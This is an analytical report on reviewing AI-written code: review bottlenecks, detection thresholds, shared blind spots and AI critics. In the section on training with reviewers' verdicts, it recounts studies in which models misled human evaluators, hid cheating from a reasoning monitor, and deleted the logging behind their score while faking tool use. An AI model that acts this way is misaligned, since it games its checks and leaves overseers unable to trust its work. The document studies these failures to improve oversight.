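Reviewers are most likely to miss security defects. Few mentioned security, although security is where AI code most clearly did worse than human code in Python. In Java, the scanner most often found sensitive information written to log files, whoever wrote the code, with about 30,000 cases in DeepSeek's code and 3,700 in people's. Braz and colleagues planted a defect of this kind, a logged password, and reviewers almost always missed it unless asked to look for security problems.

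Khojah and colleagues heard that lower-trust reviewers looked for faulty logic and higher-trust reviewers for poor quality. Neither expectation would help much in finding security flaws, because logical, tidy code can still expose a password. What to look for also depends on the language. Python reviewers have reason to check for command injection, while C reviewers have reason to check for race conditions as well as the usual buffer overflows.

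Even within one language, a single expectation of "AI code" may not suit every model. General warnings affected 27% of Qwen's Java functions, 34% of human-written ones and 70% of DeepSeek's. A reviewer equally suspicious of both models would probably raise too many objections to Qwen's code or too few to DeepSeek's.

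## Consequences for overseeing AI-written code at scale

### How much code AI writes

At some companies that build AI, people now write only a small part of the code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, cited in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. The same article describes a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code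 they contributed in 2025.

These percentages depend on what counts as code. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the AI share of merged lines at about 50%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away would have brought the figure closer to 90%.

The volume of code matters more to reviewers than the share written by AI. The average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Europa Press reports. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to read all of it at the same pace. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its second-quarter figure for the typical engineer was only 8 times the 2024 level. A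 few people running many agents can raise the average far above the typical engineer's output, so the two figures don't show that output rose fivefold in three months.

### Signs that review is the limit

Companies began to complain about review capacity well before volumes reached that level. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that output per engineer had tripled in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers were skimming many pull requests rather than reading them closely. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of these respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Since their organisations adopted AI, 38% had seen review cycles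 slow down and 25% had seen them speed up.

Anthropic and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, both sell AI reviewers, so both gain from the idea that people can't keep up. Other sources support this idea. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also reported larger changes and more pressure to work quickly, and *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, cites OpenClaw, an open-source project that had accumulated more than 2,500 pull requests.

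Most organisations have responded by reading code less closely, but they still review it. In the survey that Kerner describes, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Some 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

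### What a false alarm costs when time is fixed

A false alarm takes time from the next change in the queue. In the earlier signal-detection example, the neutral and suspicious reviewers each faced 100 changes, 10 of them defective, and raised about 28 and 45 objections respectively. If reading a change takes 20 minutes and each objection, right or wrong, adds 40 minutes of discussion and rereading, the neutral reviewer needs 52 hours and the suspicious reviewer needs 63.

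If both reviewers have only 52 hours, the suspicious one gets through 82 changes. If the team merges the other 18 unread, the suspicious reviewer catches 7.4 defects on average and the neutral one 7.7. Suspicion raises the share of defects caught in the changes reviewed but lowers the total caught. At these rates, suspicion raises the total only if an objection takes less than about 25 minutes. The team could instead hold back the 18 unread changes, which would let no extra defects through but would delay about 16 sound changes.

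When a reviewer objects to a function, an agent can save the author work by rewriting it within minutes, but the reviewer still has to read the new version, which may contain a new fault.

### When distrust is a reasonable safeguard

Many distrustful reviewers would reply that a delay wastes an afternoon, while a leak of customers' data can put a company out of business. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) make this argument in *Hedwig* for their coding agent of the same name, which learns when to ask its user for approval. They compare letting a change to an interface go unreviewed with asking an unnecessary question, which takes the developer two seconds to answer.

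The argument holds when a missed defect really is that much more harmful than a false alarm. If it is R times as harmful, a reviewer should object whenever the chance that the change is defective exceeds 1/(1 + R). This threshold is 50% when R = 1 and 1% when R = 99, so with R = 99 the reviewer should object even to a change that is 98% likely to be free of defects.

The same rule gives the best threshold in the signal detection model. If p is the share of changes that are defective, then

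c = ln[(1 − p) / (pR)] / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to 100 changes, 10 of them defective, and a reviewer with a d' of 1.5.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm (R) | Best threshold (c) | Defective changes caught (of 10) | Sound changes flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 7.7 | 20.4 |
| 30 | −0.8 | 9.4 | 46.9 |
| 100 | −1.6 | 9.9 | 72.3 |

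A reviewer of payment code who objects to half of all sound changes may therefore be acting sensibly. Studies that count false alarms without estimating the harm they do can't show that such a reviewer is too strict.

But R is easy to overestimate. When the queue is full, the harm from a false alarm includes the defects in changes that the reviewer never reaches. Objecting to a change in code review also takes far longer than the two seconds in the argument for Hedwig. And R depends on the change, not its author, so AI authorship alone is no reason to review a colour scheme with the threshold used for access control.

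A low threshold also protects only against faults that raise the reviewer's doubt. If a reviewer never thinks about permissions, a missing permission check doesn't make a change look more suspicious. For that fault, d' is zero, and the reviewer rejects changes with the fault at the same rate as changes without it. Catching 90% of missing permission checks would then mean rejecting 90% of all changes. To catch such faults without rejecting so many sound changes, the reviewer needs to look for them specifically.

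### A second reviewer with the same blind spot

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers overlook the same things. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defects are design faults, and that each reviewer misses 60% of those and 10% of the rest. One reviewer would miss 25 defects, 18 of them design faults.

A second reviewer catches fewer of the remaining defects than the overall 25% miss rate implies, because those defects are mostly design faults, which this reviewer is also bad at finding. Even if the two reviewers' misses are independent within each class of defect, the pair misses 36% of design faults and 1% of the rest. That adds up to 11.5 of the original 100 defects, 94% of them design faults. The total is nearly twice the 6.3 (25% of 25%) that the pair would miss if their misses were independent across all defects.

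| Reviewers | Design faults missed (of 30) | Other defects missed (of 70) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.0 | 7.0 | 25.0 |
| Two with the same blind spot | 10.8 | 0.7 | 11.5 |
| Three with the same blind spot | 6.5 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Two with opposite blind spots | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

In the last row, the second reviewer misses 10% of design faults and 60% of the rest. Working alone, this person would miss 45 of the 100 defects and look like the worst reviewer on the team. But adding them to the first reviewer helps more than adding another person with the first reviewer's skills, and slightly more than adding two.

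These percentages are invented, and real pairs with a shared blind spot may do worse. Assuming independence within a class is optimistic, because some design faults are harder for everyone to see.

### Training models on reviewers' verdicts

AI companies train models partly on people's judgements of their output, so a reviewer's blind spot could affect code that the reviewer never sees. A model might, for instance, be rewarded whenever the reviewer from the last example approves its change. That reviewer approves 10% of changes with an ordinary defect and 60% of changes with a design fault. Removing an ordinary defect raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, while removing a design fault raises it by only 40. The expected reward therefore rises more than twice as much when the model avoids the faults that reviewers look for. Replacing an ordinary defect with a design fault also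 raises the chance of approval by 50 points, although the code is no sounder.

Such training might still improve the code. If it removed 80% of the ordinary defects but none of the design faults, 100 defects would fall to 44, and the number that one reviewer misses would fall from 25 to 19. But the reviewer would now miss 44% of the remaining defects instead of 25%, so an approval would be weaker evidence that the code was free of defects. The greater danger is substitution, where a model learns to produce the kinds of faults that reviewers miss.

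*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers, including programs, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the programs were more convincing but no more often correct, and people approved wrong programs about 18 percentage points more often. The trained model made fewer of the common errors that people check for. It also wrote less readable code, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators devised. The model had not been asked to mislead anyone. The models in the study were small and are now very outdated.

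Later work found similar behaviour in stronger models with automated judges. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers scored a self-modifying coding agent on how rarely it faked tool use. The agent removed the logging that the score depended on, then received a perfect score while still faking tool use.

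None of these experiments trained a model on professional reviewers' verdicts, so they support the mechanism but don't show how strong it would be in code review. Hedwig is closer to everyday practice, although it learns when to ask for approval, not how to write code. Each approval or denial updates a small statistical model, and repeated approvals in one part of a project make the agent less likely to ask there again. A developer who keeps approving permission changes without noticing their faults could teach it to stop asking about permissions. Shukla and colleagues reduce this risk by also factoring in an action's security sensitivity and past failed checks, and by letting users set fixed rules.

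A safer signal would be whether approved code later failed. Few organisations could supply this data, since only 22% of respondents in Kerner's report said their organisation tracked defects that reach production.

### AI critics

AI critics are the main way to get more code reviewed without adding human reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, partly with bugs that people had planted. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer problems that didn't exist.

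Critics are now a routine part of code review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that over one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its own critic, and that engineers marked under 1% of the critic's findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a finding without marking it, so the true rate of false alarms could be higher.

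Anthropic also ran an automated review over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai site. Human engineers had already missed these bugs, so the figure isn't a general detection rate. It suggests that automated review can catch some bugs that engineers miss, and that many bugs get past both.

Zhou measured both detection and false rejection. His pipeline of AI agents writes tools for analysing astronomical data, and each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different company. He planted 65 defects and added 69 control changes with no planted defect. The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects. The AI reviewer stopped 46 of the other 47, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls.

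Those rates imply a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8 and a criterion (c) of about −1.1, meaning that the reviewer distinguishes defective changes from sound ones well but is strongly inclined to reject both. If only a tenth of changes were defective, this reviewer would catch nearly all of them, but more than 80% of the changes rejected would be sound.

Zhou compared eight models in the same role. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, and their verdicts changed when they were given the same sound package again. Part of the trade-off may come from how Zhou counted errors. All 113 of the GPT models' rejections of controls cited inadequate tests, and most of the objections identified real weaknesses, so these rejections weren't necessarily false alarms.

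Zhou chose the strictest model because it detected the most defects. Its false rejections went back to another AI for revision rather than to a person, which makes a low threshold for rejection much more practical than it is for human reviewers. Strictness still had a downside. In one run, the reviewer rejected all five versions of a tool over the code's robustness, and the analysis recovered only 8 of 14 published measurements. Two other runs with the same models recovered all 14.

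AI reviewers can share blind spots, too. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of a series of short Python functions and had AI models review every function five times. Claude caught every textbook error, such as a wrong page boundary, but never noticed that an interest-rate function used the wrong method by bond-market conventions. In all five reviews, it questioned the sorting instead and declared the function correct. In a second test with four AI reviewers, none ever noticed that a function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Three of the four also missed swapped fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft in every review, while Gemini caught the swap every time.

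Those tests were very small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to suit his argument, but they still show why the choice of critic matters. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those same agents had written. A model from another company is probably a better reviewer, as the fuel example suggests, but it can't check code against a rule it hasn't been given.

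Attempts to make AI critics less noisy can also reproduce a human blind spot. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, sample instructions reserve the "Important" label for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, and allow at most five minor comments per review. This limits remarks about naming, but it may also leave a duplicated function among the minor comments or unlisted altogether, unless the team has a policy against duplication.

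### Remedies for narrow review

Little evidence supports provenance labels as a remedy. In the experiments described earlier, the labels made reviewers look longer, but the largest experiment found no clear effect on decisions. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes more detailed signals that show the risk and the AI's confidence for each part of a change. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed another 43 professionals. Their views may help in designing the signals, but they don't show that the signals would make reviewers more accurate. The confidence signals would also have to be reliable, and JetBrains points out that the code doesn't show how confident the model was in it.

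Better evidence supports asking reviewers to look for a specific kind of defect. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a one-line request to look for security problems greatly improved detection, and adding a checklist brought no measurable further improvement. A team whose reviewers concentrate on logic could add one question to its review form, such as whose data the new code can return. This takes little effort, but it won't help people who don't know what a vulnerability looks like, and nobody has ruled out that it draws attention away from other faults.

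If the calculation above is roughly right, dividing defect types among reviewers should work better than asking two people to check everything. In experiments, reviewers' attention was easy to direct, and those given the same list of problems tended to comment on the same lines. Giving them different lists should therefore lead them to examine different lines. This evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments compared divided review with ordinary review of AI-written code. A practical drawback is that both reviewers have to understand the change before they can judge their parts of it. Where time is short, a scanner or an AI critic could take one of the parts.

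The cost ratio implies that riskier changes should get deeper review. Kerner quotes Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, who would have an engineer responsible for the area review any change to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structure or shared interfaces, whoever wrote the code. Most low-risk changes at his company merge without human review. If an engineer merges risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's work until their record improves.

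Selective review then depends on recognising which changes are risky, and small changes can be. Anthropic's critic gives large or complex changes a deeper reading, but the company's own example of a dangerous change was a single line that looked routine and would have broken a service's authentication. Automated risk estimates have had little testing. In one trial of Hedwig with a simulated cautious developer, an AI judge decided that 4 of 11 edits needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about six edits, including all four. Claude Code, working from written rules, asked about two of the four and no others. With a simulated permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig still asked four.

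A team that stops reviewing changes it has labeled low-risk will stop learning whether those labels are right. Reviewing a random sample of these changes would reveal labeling mistakes before they caused serious problems.

Executable specifications are statements of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. They are the most reliable remedy for faults that somebody can describe in advance. A specification for the invoice example might read, "Given an invoice that belongs to one customer, when another customer requests it, then the request fails." Code without the permission check fails that test every time, regardless of what the reviewer was paying attention to.

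Specifications caught every bug in Zietsman's experiments, including those that all the AI reviewers missed. This was almost inevitable, because he had written each specification to target a bug he had planted. In one experiment, he at first mistakenly included the rule that the code broke in the functions' descriptions, which gave the AI reviewer something to compare the code with. He had to remove the rules to test the reviewer without a specification. Written requirements may therefore help a reviewer even if nobody turns them into tests.

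Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user must check whether they capture the intent. A person who writes the specification before the agent starts avoids this problem, but can include only the requirements they think of. Specifications also do little to catch design faults, since a duplicated function behaves just as the original does.

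Reviewers rarely discover their own blind spots. Planting known defects and telling reviewers which ones they missed would address this problem, which the other remedies do not. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions performed, though practice may explain some of the gain.

Ordinary reviews can't provide this measurement because defects are too rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about AI graders that applies equally to people. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a natural sample of 100 contains only two, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If a reviewer finds 70% of 40 planted defects, their true detection rate is roughly between 56% and 84%. To measure detection of logic, design and security defects separately with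 that precision, a team would need 120 planted defects, 40 of each type.

Each planted defect takes review time that the team is already short of, and someone has to make sure that none reaches customers. A team could pool results across reviewers to find shared blind spots with fewer planted defects per person. It would also need to include correct changes, as in Zhou's test, or reviewers who object to everything would score well.
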